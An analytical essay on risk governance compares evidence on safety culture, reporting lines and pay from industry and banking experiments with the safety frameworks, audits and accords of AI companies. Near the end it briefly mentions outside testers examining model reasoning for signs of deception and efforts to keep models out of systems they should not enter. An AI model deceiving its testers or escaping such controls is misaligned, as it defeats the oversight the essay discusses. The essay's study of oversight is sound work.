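The studies of safety climate do not show that culture matters more than structure or pay, because their questionnaires cover all three. Beus and colleagues define climate as what employees think of their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. When the evaluator says that her company takes warnings seriously, she may be describing her colleagues' habits or a rule that sends every warning to the risk officer.

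Christian and colleagues also report separate results for parts of the climate. At group level, injuries correlated most strongly with how the organisation selects, trains and rewards its staff (−0.46). The correlation with management's commitment to safety was −0.36. Hopkins could cite these figures to support his view that culture follows from how a company organises and pays people. But each figure is based on only three samples and their margins of error overlap, so they can't show whether he is right.

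The bank studies have the opposite problem, because they measure structure from public documents but do not measure culture. The variation their measurements leave unexplained may partly reflect culture, but it also reflects customers, funding habits and luck. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removed the effect of any lasting culture. This made their estimate for structure more credible, but it meant they could not estimate how much culture mattered.

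The evidence that structure matters is somewhat better than the evidence that culture does. The index was measured before the outcome, the outcome was hard to hide, and the association held when each bank was compared with itself over time. This supports the claim that giving a risk function real standing probably reduces a bank's losses a little in ordinary years and perhaps more in a crisis. There is also good evidence that something more lasting than structure matters, but nobody has shown that it is culture. To find out, researchers would have to record the formal structure from documents, measure culture without asking about that structure, and follow the same organisations for years. Randomised experiments can avoid part of the problem by changing pay or audit for some people and not others.

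### From minor injuries to catastrophes

Most of the injuries in these studies are cuts, falls and sprains, but some people have long argued that such injuries are still evidence about disasters. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every serious injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many companies concluded that they could prevent serious injuries by reducing minor ones.

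Minor injuries are a guide to the risk of a major accident only if the two have the same causes. Suppose a chemical plant has 330 minor injuries a year, 300 from lifting and tripping and 30 from leaks, and only leaks can lead to an explosion. If the plant halves the injuries from lifting and tripping, its injury rate falls by 45% but its chance of an explosion stays the same. BP's managers at Texas City were in roughly this position when they relied on a good injury rate.

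There is less statistical evidence on more serious harm. The correlation between climate and later serious injuries was only −0.08, from two samples covering 50 groups, and the margin of error ran from a moderate benefit to a small harm. Beus and colleagues also found that climate scores predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period. A survey that is useful for the next six months may be little help in predicting a disaster that happens once in thirty years. In *Leading and lagging*, Payne et al. (2010) came closer to major hazards by studying process safety climate in the chemical industry, both as a predictor of incidents and as a reaction to them.

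The bank studies have a milder version of the same problem. Tail risk covers about 12 bad days a year, and most of those do not threaten a bank's survival. The results for 2007–2008 concern a real catastrophe, but the 72 banks all went through the same crisis, so they are not 72 independent tests. A crisis that started outside American housing might have hurt different banks, although this is less of a worry because many of the same banks also suffered in 1998.

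Disasters are too rare to compare directly. If a good culture halved the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, researchers would need nearly 50,000 years of operation from organizations with that culture, and as many from organizations without it, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Researchers can count smaller events instead, but then they have to show, for each kind of disaster, that those events share its causes.

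## Experiments on pay, audit and culture

Experiments can separate causes that remained mixed together in the comparisons between banks. Economists have compared pollution auditors and loan officers who got new pay or working rules with others who didn't. Mistakes in these jobs eventually show up as river pollution and unpaid loans. Culture is much harder to change on purpose, and experiments on it have been shorter and have given conflicting results.

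### Auditors who worked for the factories they checked

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. Audit teams needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, a firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors apparently skipped measurements and wrote down acceptable numbers.

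*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this arrangement at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor by lot and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, while the other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeats earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

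Near the end of the experiment, engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants that hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported that soot and dust from boilers were within the legal limit at 93% of these plants, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above the limit. The table shows how many readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in this range, because a narrow pass attracts little attention.

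| Who chose the auditor | Auditors' readings just inside the limit | Engineers' readings just inside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%, though the table suggests some auditors still invented numbers.

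Some audit firms worked under both arrangements in the same year, and they reported passes 18 percentage points less often at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the engineers' readings, shows a difference in the same direction, but its margin of error includes zero. The improvement therefore probably didn't come from finding more honest firms. The honesty of a firm's reports seems to have depended on who was paying, even though its culture was presumably much the same under both arrangements.

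Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the drop was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to gain from cleaning up. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group may make the effect look larger than it is. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

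Factory owners had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. Better audits might have reduced pollution much less if no one with the power to impose such penalties had read them.

Hopkins could reasonably cite this experiment as evidence for his view, although it is usually thought of as one about incentives. Taking the choice of auditor away from the plant changes who answers to whom, much like moving a safety engineer out from under the refinery manager. Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together and can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They also doubt that the parts would work well separately.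 A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked his readings, and an auditor who depended on plants to hire him again would still want to be known as lenient.

### Loan officers who were paid by volume

In 2005 one of the largest commercial banks in the United States changed the pay of about half the small-business loan officers in its New England division. Their fixed salary was replaced with 80% of that salary plus a bonus. Half the bonus depended on how much they lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on speed. The bank hoped they would seek out new customers.

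The bank kept its checks on bad lending. A committee at each branch still had to approve every loan, and it included the branch manager, whose pay didn't depend on the bonus scheme. Risk staff monitored exceptions to the bank's guidelines. Loan officers couldn't take part in the scheme if reviewers found more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory.

Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied more than 30,000 applications that over 130 officers handled in 2004 and 2005. The officers on the new pay scheme made 31% more loans, and their average loan was 15% larger. They made more loans by approving more of the applications they received, not by attracting more or better ones. In 17% of cases they lent more than the customer had asked for, compared with about 3.5% among the other officers. The share of loans that fell at least 90 days behind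 within a year rose by 1.2 percentage points, from 4.3%.

On paper these loans looked no riskier than before, with similar credit scores for the borrowers and similar risk ratings from the officers. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers had ignored bad signs that nobody recorded, such as a worrying answer in an interview. This is an inference from the extra defaults, but a plausible one. The bank's statistical model for predicting defaults also stopped working for the new loans, particularly the unusually large ones, because it relied on loans that officers had made under different conditions.

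The bank's risk division, its second line, eventually got the scheme stopped. It checked the results every month, and at the start of 2006 it told management that defaults were higher than expected and recommended going back to fixed salaries. Management agreed, although the scheme had increased lending as intended. This showed that an independent risk function can win an argument with people who want growth, but the division had a year of missed payments as evidence, and each bad loan was small compared with the bank. A risk officer who wanted equivalent evidence about a dangerous AI model might not get it until the model had harmed people.

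The comparison was not fully random, because the bank chose officers for the new scheme by which of its two personnel computer systems held their records. The two systems were left over from an earlier merger. The groups looked alike in 2004, and approvals rose as soon as the scheme began, so an unrelated cause seems unlikely. But the bank also told these officers to look for customers, so some of the effect could have come from the change in their job, not just the bonus.

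Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, controlled pay more tightly, though in a less natural setting. They brought experienced loan officers from Indian commercial banks into a laboratory to judge actual loan applications, and collected 14,675 decisions under different pay schemes. The baseline scheme paid a modest reward for approving loans that turned out well. When the researchers paid officers for every loan they approved, profit per loan fell by up to 5% of a typical loan's value. When they paid a larger reward for good loans and imposed a penalty for bad ones, officers examined applications more carefully, and profit per loan rose by up to 3.5% of a typical loan's value.

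Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for flat pay applies where an employer can't measure the careful part of a job. In the Indian experiment, the researchers knew which loans had gone bad, so they could reward care directly, and this worked better than weak incentives. An AI company could reward parts of its risk work in a similar way, for instance by paying evaluators for flaws that other testers later confirm, but it would be much harder to reward a research lead for preventing a disaster.

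Officers whose pay gave them a strong reason to approve loans also gave those loans better risk ratings, by as much as 0.3 standard deviations, whatever the quality of the loan. Cole and colleagues point out that a bank could hold worse loans under a volume scheme while its own ratings made them look safer. A risk committee that relied on those ratings would be reassured just when the loans had become worse. The same could happen with the evaluator's finding if the person who decides how serious it is will get a bonus for launching on time. That person needn't be lying, since someone who wants to approve a launch may come to believe it is safe.

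Companies often postpone part of a bonus to encourage people to think further ahead. In this experiment, under the scheme that rewarded good loans and penalised bad ones, delaying pay by three months reduced the effort officers put into checking applications by between 5% and 14%. The delay also reduced the damage from paying by volume. Postponing a bonus seems to weaken its incentive, whether helpful or harmful, so a board might want to postpone launch bonuses but pay bonuses for careful testing straight away.

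Cole and colleagues also gave some of the officers psychological tests. Officers with certain personality traits worked more carefully under every pay scheme, but cautious and overconfident officers responded similarly to changes in pay. Hiring more cautious people would therefore not have protected a bank from the effects of a volume bonus. Officers paid for every approval still rejected some applications, perhaps because they were concerned about their reputations or careers. A shared norm against reckless lending could have a similar effect.

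### Reminding bankers of their profession

Researchers can't randomly assign people to spend years in different company cultures, so Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tried to remind people of the culture they already worked in. They asked some employees of a large international bank about their work and others about unrelated matters. Everyone then tossed a coin in private and reported the results, knowing that some results would earn them money. The researchers couldn't tell whether any one person had cheated, but they could compare each group's reported wins with the roughly half expected from honest reporting.

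The experiment involved about 200 bank employees, according to the University of Zurich. Discover's *Bankers' Bad Behavior Is Driven by Workplace Culture* reports that the comparison group claimed to have won 51.6% of their tosses, which is close to what honest people would report. The employees reminded of their profession claimed 58.2%. If they really won half, they misreported about one losing toss in six. Questions about banking had no such effect on 222 university students. Maréchal told Inverse that the comparison group's honesty suggested bankers were not especially dishonest people, which left workplace culture as the likely cause.

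Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the test elsewhere. Inverse reports that they tested 148 employees of a bank in the Middle East and 620 of a bank in Asia. Some people cheated, but the reminder didn't make either group significantly more dishonest. The two samples together were nearly four times the size of the original one, so chance in a small sample is not a very good explanation for the different result.

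*Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that the researchers approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two agreed to take part, both commercial banks. A bank whose managers suspect that its staff would cheat has a reason to refuse. The institute acknowledges that the low participation made it difficult to test the original finding properly.

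Rahwan and Fasolo take the results as evidence that banking culture varies between institutions and countries. They may be right, which would mean that some banks have avoided the problem. But three banks are too few to distinguish real variation from a first result that happened to be wrong. We should not treat the 2014 finding as a fact about bankers in general, let alone about people who work at AI companies.

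Both experiments compared employees of the same bank, some of whom had just been reminded of their jobs. A difference between the groups therefore shows only the effect of the reminder, which is narrower than the effect of the bank's culture. If the culture made staff dishonest all the time, the comparison group would cheat too, and the reminder might make no difference, so a result of zero doesn't mean that the culture is healthy.

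Cohn and other researchers later tested a question more relevant to risk culture, whether professional norms lead people to take too many risks. They reminded some employees at several banks of their profession, then gave all the participants an investment task with real money. The employees who got the reminder took significantly less risk than the others, the opposite of what critics of banking culture would expect. Perhaps thinking about work also reminded them of their compliance training.

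### Changing pay and culture together

The 2014 researchers suggested a professional oath and ethics training for bankers, but thought it most important to change the financial incentives that encourage dishonesty, according to Chicago Booth's *How banking industry breeds dishonesty*. One later experiment changed both pay and something like culture, so their effects can be compared more directly.

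Sheedy, Zhang and Tam (2019), in *Incentives and culture in risk compliance*, tested 269 finance professionals. According to FINSIA (2017), an Australian association for people who work in finance, participants could make up to 60 investments in a one-hour session. They did simple analysis with a calculator before each decision and had a written risk policy to follow. Some earned a fixed amount, while others earned more if their investments had higher expected profits. According to PFL Research's *Profit-first culture study*, the researchers imitated a workplace culture by showing participants a short text and a picture that emphasised either profit or risk, and repeating them during the session.

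Fixed pay raised the share of participants who followed the policy by as much as 25.1 percentage points, and they did about as much work. The Conversation's *Why bankers so often fail to comply with policies and regulations* adds that compliance fell further when the imaginary managers and co-workers also cared mainly about profit. PFL Research puts compliance at 68.6% without the profit incentive and 42.3% with it, so nearly a third of people broke the policy even when they had no money to gain.

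Sheedy told Yun (2017), in *Profit-based incentives hurt compliance*, that the incentives also made the culture less favourable to risk management. This would support the view that employees learn what a company values from what it pays for. But the researchers asked participants about the culture after they had decided whether to obey the policy. Those who had broken it for money might have preferred to remember the culture as tolerant of violations. An hour-long session is also too short for people to develop shared habits of their own.

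### Why the evidence on pay is stronger

The best pay experiments changed real jobs for at least a year and measured results that the people involved couldn't easily disguise. A loan officer who gives a bad loan a good rating still can't make the borrower repay it. The culture experiments used artificial tasks, and in the coin-tossing test the researchers had to infer dishonesty from group averages.

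Researchers can also change pay itself, even if a volume bonus in a laboratory is smaller than one at a bank. In these experiments they could change only a sign of culture, such as a paragraph about profit-minded colleagues, which is a weak substitute for years of watching which colleagues get promoted. Paying for volume reduced the quality of lending in both New England and India, whereas the effect of reminding bankers of their profession did not appear at the next two banks where researchers tested it.

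The evidence supports the claim that a bonus for volume can defeat formal checks even when nobody has changed the checks, but not that pay matters more than culture. Economists can study pay easily because a company can change a bonus scheme in a day, whereas they have so far tested only small changes to culture. The difference between the 25 points from fixed pay and the effect of a paragraph and a picture is therefore not a good reason for a company to spend its effort on pay.

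A large company could run a more serious test of culture by choosing half of its teams at random and having their managers, for a year, publicly thank anyone who reports a problem, even if the report delays the work. An independent group could plant the same number of harmless errors in every team's work and count how many each team reported. This would avoid the difficulty that Edmondson found in hospitals, because the company would know how many errors had been planted. Pay and reporting lines would stay the same, so neither could explain a difference between the two groups of teams.

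### From a loan to a model launch

None of the people in these experiments worked at an AI company, and their decisions were unlike a decision to delay a model. Sheedy's participants had a written limit and a calculator, and could check within a minute whether an investment complied. An AI company's evaluator has no such quick check. Loan officers make hundreds of decisions and find out fairly soon how many were wrong. An AI company launches a few major models a year, and several executives argue over each one while customers wait.

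It isn't clear whether these differences would make incentives more or less powerful. Small payments changed people's behaviour in the laboratory, and someone whose shares could make her rich has far more at stake. But she might also think much harder about a decision that could hurt many people than about imaginary investments. Cole and colleagues warn that laboratories probably understate how much people worry about their careers. At an AI company, that worry could make a manager more cautious or less, since she might fear being blamed for a disaster or for a delay.

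The Gujarat experiment suggests the most practical change for an AI company. The company could pay its model testers from a budget that the product teams don't control, assign them to projects at random, and have outsiders repeat a fifth of their tests without warning. But the engineers in Gujarat measured known chemicals with standard equipment, so a large gap between two readings was good evidence that someone had made up a number. Two honest teams testing the same AI model can get quite different results because one found a better way to draw out its abilities. The company would have to learn how much honest testers' results normally differ before penalising anyone for a wrong result.

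## What AI companies have put on paper

By late 2025, twelve AI companies had published frontier safety frameworks, as they had promised at an international summit in Seoul the year before. Six others had made the same promise but had not published one. The frameworks are the easiest evidence to get about risk governance at AI companies, because anyone can read and compare them. They can show whether a company has named someone to receive an evaluator's warning and whether that person could stop a launch, but not whether a research lead would pass the warning on.

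### Scoring twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave equal weight to four areas: finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governing them. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% if the framework left the subject out to 100% if it covered the subject fully, and commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". One researcher did the initial scoring of the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. The scores are based only on the frameworks and exclude the companies' other publications, such as the reports that come with new models.

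The median company scored 18% overall and 20% for risk governance. Anthropic scored highest on both, with 34% and 49%, and Cohere lowest, with 8% and 7%. The scores are low partly because the criteria describe practices that other industries have had decades to develop. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 75% for governance if it matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion, so most of what the typical framework lacks already appears in other companies' frameworks.

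| Part of risk governance | Best score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding on a launch | 75% (six companies) | Four more scored at least 50% |
| Risk committee of the board | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) | Nine scored 10% or less |
| Executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | Eight scored 0% |
| Central risk function | 50% (NVIDIA) | Nine scored 0% |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | Seven scored 0% |
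| Risk culture in daily work | 75% (NVIDIA) | Eight scored 10% or less |

Most of the companies have written down how they decide whether to launch a model, but far fewer have named anyone whose job is to argue against launching. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to train or release models and oversees the framework. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer belongs to the first or second line of defence. This matters because an officer who makes the decision with the chief executive is badly placed to challenge it.

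OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and recommends what to do, but executives can decide without it. A committee of the board can then reverse their decision. On paper, an evaluator's warning could therefore lead to a veto, though perhaps only after the executives had decided.

Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. G42 came second for governance, with 38%. The help could have raised G42's score without any favouritism, because a company advised by its assessors will tend to write what they look for.

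The weakness in governance was already known in February 2025, when the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that safety frameworks needed to deal with risk governance. Companies have since revised their frameworks, and some of the revisions made commitments weaker or less specific. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils with a part in safety decisions, but in its next version it replaced the names with "appropriate governance function". Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its promises. Neither company clearly explained these changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies stopped these practices or only stopped promising them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally and did publish its reasons. The change came too late to affect its scores.

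### What a culture score measures

Stelling and colleagues scored three aspects of risk culture: tone from the top, daily work, and speaking up. NVIDIA did best on daily work because it describes regular safety drills and interviews in which engineers discuss early signs of risk. Anthropic got 50% for compulsory training in information security. xAI also got 50% for saying that it may survey employees about important future developments in AI, though such a survey need not cover whether they feel able to object to a launch.

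Tone from the top was even easier to write down. xAI earned 50% partly by stating that it "seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models". A chief executive could have signed that sentence whether or not they cared about risk.

The scores for speaking up rest on more concrete commitments. Anthropic got 90% for promising that staff can report breaches of the framework anonymously, that it will protect them from retaliation, and that complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to the board. An auditor could check each of these promises, but they concern structure more than culture. None of the three headings covers pay.

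NVIDIA's lead is also hard to interpret, because the company is best known for its chips and is not among the five that Stelling and colleagues place at the frontier of AI. A company outside those five has the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. The leading developers may have something to learn from the others, or, as Stelling and colleagues also suggest, a company whose models worry nobody can publish ambitious promises because it faces little pressure to carry them out. The second explanation fits Meyer and Rowan's argument that organizations adopt formal policies to appear legitimate and often keep them separate from their actual work.

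### When conduct counts too

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave seven experts evidence on nine companies, including published policies, news reports and survey answers from the companies that responded. The experts graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. In the July edition, xAI got an F both overall and for governance and accountability. The institute still listed that edition as current in early December.

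The table lists SaferAI's scores for risk governance alongside the Future of Life Institute's grades for governance and accountability. The earlier grades come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), published in the same month as SaferAI's study.

| Company | SaferAI, December 2025 | Institute, December 2025 | Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B- | B |
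| OpenAI | 35% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Meta | 15% | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C- | C- |

SaferAI scored xAI's written framework as high as Anthropic's on culture in daily work, but the institute's experts gave xAI's governance a failing grade. The two results are not closely comparable, so we can't conclude from them that xAI writes well about culture but behaves badly. SaferAI scored a framework from August 2025, while the institute collected evidence until June 2026. The institute's experts were also judging other things: the company's legal structure, how open and how good its whistleblowing policy was, and how it had treated people who raised concerns. The institute says its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe from outside.

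The F is also a limited guide to xAI's conduct. According to the institute, the weaker companies' governance grades depended largely on an absence of evidence. For the first time since the index began, xAI had not returned the survey, which could reflect either a bad culture or mere secrecy.

The one direct mismatch concerns whistleblowing. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75% for promising in its framework to protect whistleblowers, but the institute found that by mid-2026 only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. A company can evidently score well for promising a protection without publishing its terms.

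Meta is a clearer case of conduct contradicting a written policy, because the experts could examine both. They thought its whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other attempts to suppress dissent.

A framework can also mislead readers when it doesn't reflect what has happened. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual report on them. Grok 4 exceeded the threshold for cyberattack capabilities in xAI's draft framework. xAI removed the draft's thresholds for dangerous capabilities from the final version, published in August, so someone who read only that version would not know they had existed.

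Documents can also make a company look worse than it is. Google DeepMind scored below xAI for governance on paper, but the institute's experts graded DeepMind higher both times. DeepMind no longer names its councils, but they may still meet. SaferAI's method would miss this, since a company with strong habits and short documents scores badly. It would also miss thresholds set too high to catch anything, because the scores record whether a process exists and reflect little of its quality.

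SaferAI and the institute broadly agree that Anthropic and OpenAI have the most developed governance. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade the frameworks, although its own experts chose the grades. Both organisations also depend heavily on what companies decide to publish.

### What outside rules now ask for

Until recently, a company could leave risk governance out of its framework without breaking any rule. Companies can now sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and assuring the board that the process works. These duties closely match the roles of the board and the three lines.

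Signatories also have to promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code's examples of evidence for one include leaders explaining the framework to staff, staff being able to challenge decisions, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Other examples are anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, staff using the internal reporting channels, and the company acting on their reports without retaliating.

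This is a better description of culture than the one SaferAI could score, because it covers incentives and employees' experience. It also treats reports as a healthy sign, so a company isn't rewarded for having none. But these are only examples, so a company can choose the evidence that suits it. A survey may also miss the most frightened employees, as the American aviation regulator's survey could have done. Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so the public may never see the survey results. xAI signed the Code's safety chapter in 2025, while Meta declined to sign the Code at all.

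In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to replace "will" with "may" in their frameworks, since weaker commitments are harder to violate. Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028, but weak commitments may limit those too. Auditors can establish that a company followed its own rules, but if the rules leave every important choice to the chief executive, almost any launch will pass.

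The White House has gone further in some respects with an accord on "super intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, which the frameworks mostly lacked. None of the six companies had scored above 25% for internal audit.

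Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed a timetable with the government on 3 December. By the end of 2026 they are to announce a process for keeping models out of computer systems they shouldn't enter, and to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day. None of these dates had arrived in early December, so the accord had not yet produced any audits that outsiders could assess.

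The AI companies will hire their own auditors, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. An AI company and its auditor have more reputation to lose than a textile plant does, but the auditor will still depend on the company it checks.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would admit embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside an AI company instead of receiving a finished model shortly before launch. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Such an evaluator might see a worrying result while the research lead was still deciding what to do with it.

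OpenAI has since begun to carry out its promise, though perhaps not in full. In *AI #195*, the commentator Zvi called its arrangement "somewhat embedded evaluators". Zvi also mentions, in *AI #197*, a second essay in which Amodei describes steps Anthropic has taken towards the legislation he wants. To judge either arrangement, we would need to know who chooses the evaluators, what they may see, and whether they can publish a finding the company dislikes. All twelve companies' frameworks scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports.

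Members of Congress have proposed taking some of these choices away from the companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would set up a new federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. Under one of them, a draft of the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The other two bills rely on independent verification organisations. None is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months.

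### Designing an internal auditor, and capturing one

An internal audit team can watch a company for years, unlike outside auditors, who are there only temporarily. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) set out the choices a company would face in building such a team. They found little evidence that AI companies currently get independent checks on their governance as a whole, although the companies do commission outside tests of particular models and obtain security certificates.

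The first choice is what to audit. Auditors can examine the model, for instance by checking whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how it really behaves. They can examine the systems around it, such as the security of its weights and the monitoring of its users. Or they can examine governance, meaning who decides on a launch, what those people learn beforehand and whether they follow the framework. Model audits give the most direct evidence about danger, but they go out of date quickly and can delay a release. Governance audits are cheap, stay current longer and cause little disruption.

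An auditor who reads only a company's written procedures can miss a danger entirely. In 2017, Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and written procedures for incidents, but its staff had not fixed a known software flaw, and attackers used it.

A company must also decide who does its internal audit. Its own employees know how things are done and can keep confidential information inside the company, but outsiders may feel that the company is assessing itself. An external firm looks more independent, though it may hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. A company can move to this arrangement later. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

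Timing is more of a problem. In most industries, auditors look at high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover about three launches at a time. Auditors can do a quicker, more limited review in six to eight weeks, but the evaluator found her problem ten days before launch, so even that would have been too late. Internal auditors could still discover afterwards that someone had buried her warning, and this might make the next lead more careful.

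To discover that the lead had kept the result to himself, auditors would have to interview staff, read incident records and check test logs. Organisation charts and policies show how a company means to work, and system documents show how it has designed its controls, but these would look the same whether or not he had reported the result. Gomez and colleagues make the same point with the Boeing 737 MAX, where the company had documented procedures and people did not follow them.

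Each of these choices gives managers a way to capture the auditors without openly interfering. They can encourage a plan full of governance reviews, which cause no delays. They can staff the team with people from the safety department, who will then audit controls they helped to design. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest a cooling-off period before such transfers. Managers can also pay the auditors partly in company shares, which would give them a financial stake in a launch. The same kind of stake weakened the risk manager in Landier and colleagues' model. The usual protection is that the auditors report to the board, which also approves their plan.

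Auditors' access is the hardest to protect, because managers have a good reason to restrict it. Someone who stole a model's weights could do great harm, and each extra person with access adds to the risk. When a company cites security to keep an auditor from seeing a system, the reason may be real or an excuse. Companies can reduce the problem with supervised rooms and access that expires. OpenAI, for example, gave Apollo Research, an outside testing group, limited and temporary access to the private reasoning of two models to look for signs of deception.

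Gomez and colleagues had no working example at a frontier AI company on which to test this design advice. If a company refuses the access an audit needs, they want the auditor to tell the board that she can give only limited assurance and to explain what was missing. The directors could then insist on more access before the next launch, if they were willing to delay it.

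## What AI company staff report

Only people inside a company know whether warnings like the evaluator's get past the research lead, and what managers do with them. Many more of them spoke publicly in 2026 than in earlier years. Some had resigned, others were still employed, and a few dozen talked to reporters anonymously.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the start of October 2026, after three and a half years there. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework, so he knew the company's formal procedures better than most of its critics did. He explained why he left in an essay in The Atlantic.

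David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety lead, criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment: releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and improving the safeguards. In an NPR interview transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, he said this had worked well for chatbots but that AI agents that act in the world need far more rigour and redundancy. CursDeGuvernare's *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează*, a Romanian account of his essay, reports the central step of his argument, which is that trial and error guarantees occasional failures and that these get bigger as systems become more capable.

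If he is right, a company can learn from every mistake and still become more dangerous. Suppose each round of fixes halves the chance of a serious failure, while each new model triples the harm a failure would do. The expected harm then rises by half with every model, and after four models it is about five times its original level.

Robinson blames this method on the kind of people who succeed in Silicon Valley. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him saying their approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He also says that in his time at OpenAI he never met a colleague who had worked on keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him calling his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make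 good choices.

This could explain how a company can follow a framework and still get little protection from it. Under a framework, staff are meant to decide in advance which results would be too dangerous. Someone who expects to fix problems later can complete every step and still interpret each unclear result optimistically, as the research lead might when he decides the simulated network was too easy. Robinson's argument therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI having broken its own rules.

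He wants AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other industries. Before anyone builds much more capable systems, he also wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. In the NPR interview he added that governments could make redundancy an expectation. These proposals are mostly about hiring, research and regulation, but hiring many aviation engineers might well change a company's habits too.

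OpenAI pointed to its pauses in its reply. It also said it was strengthening security in its research and testing environments, training models to do tasks responsibly, working with more outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring. Robinson could answer that these measures followed a summer of incidents and are themselves trial and error. The pauses are a better reply, because a company that relied entirely on fixing problems afterwards would have little reason to stop beforehand.

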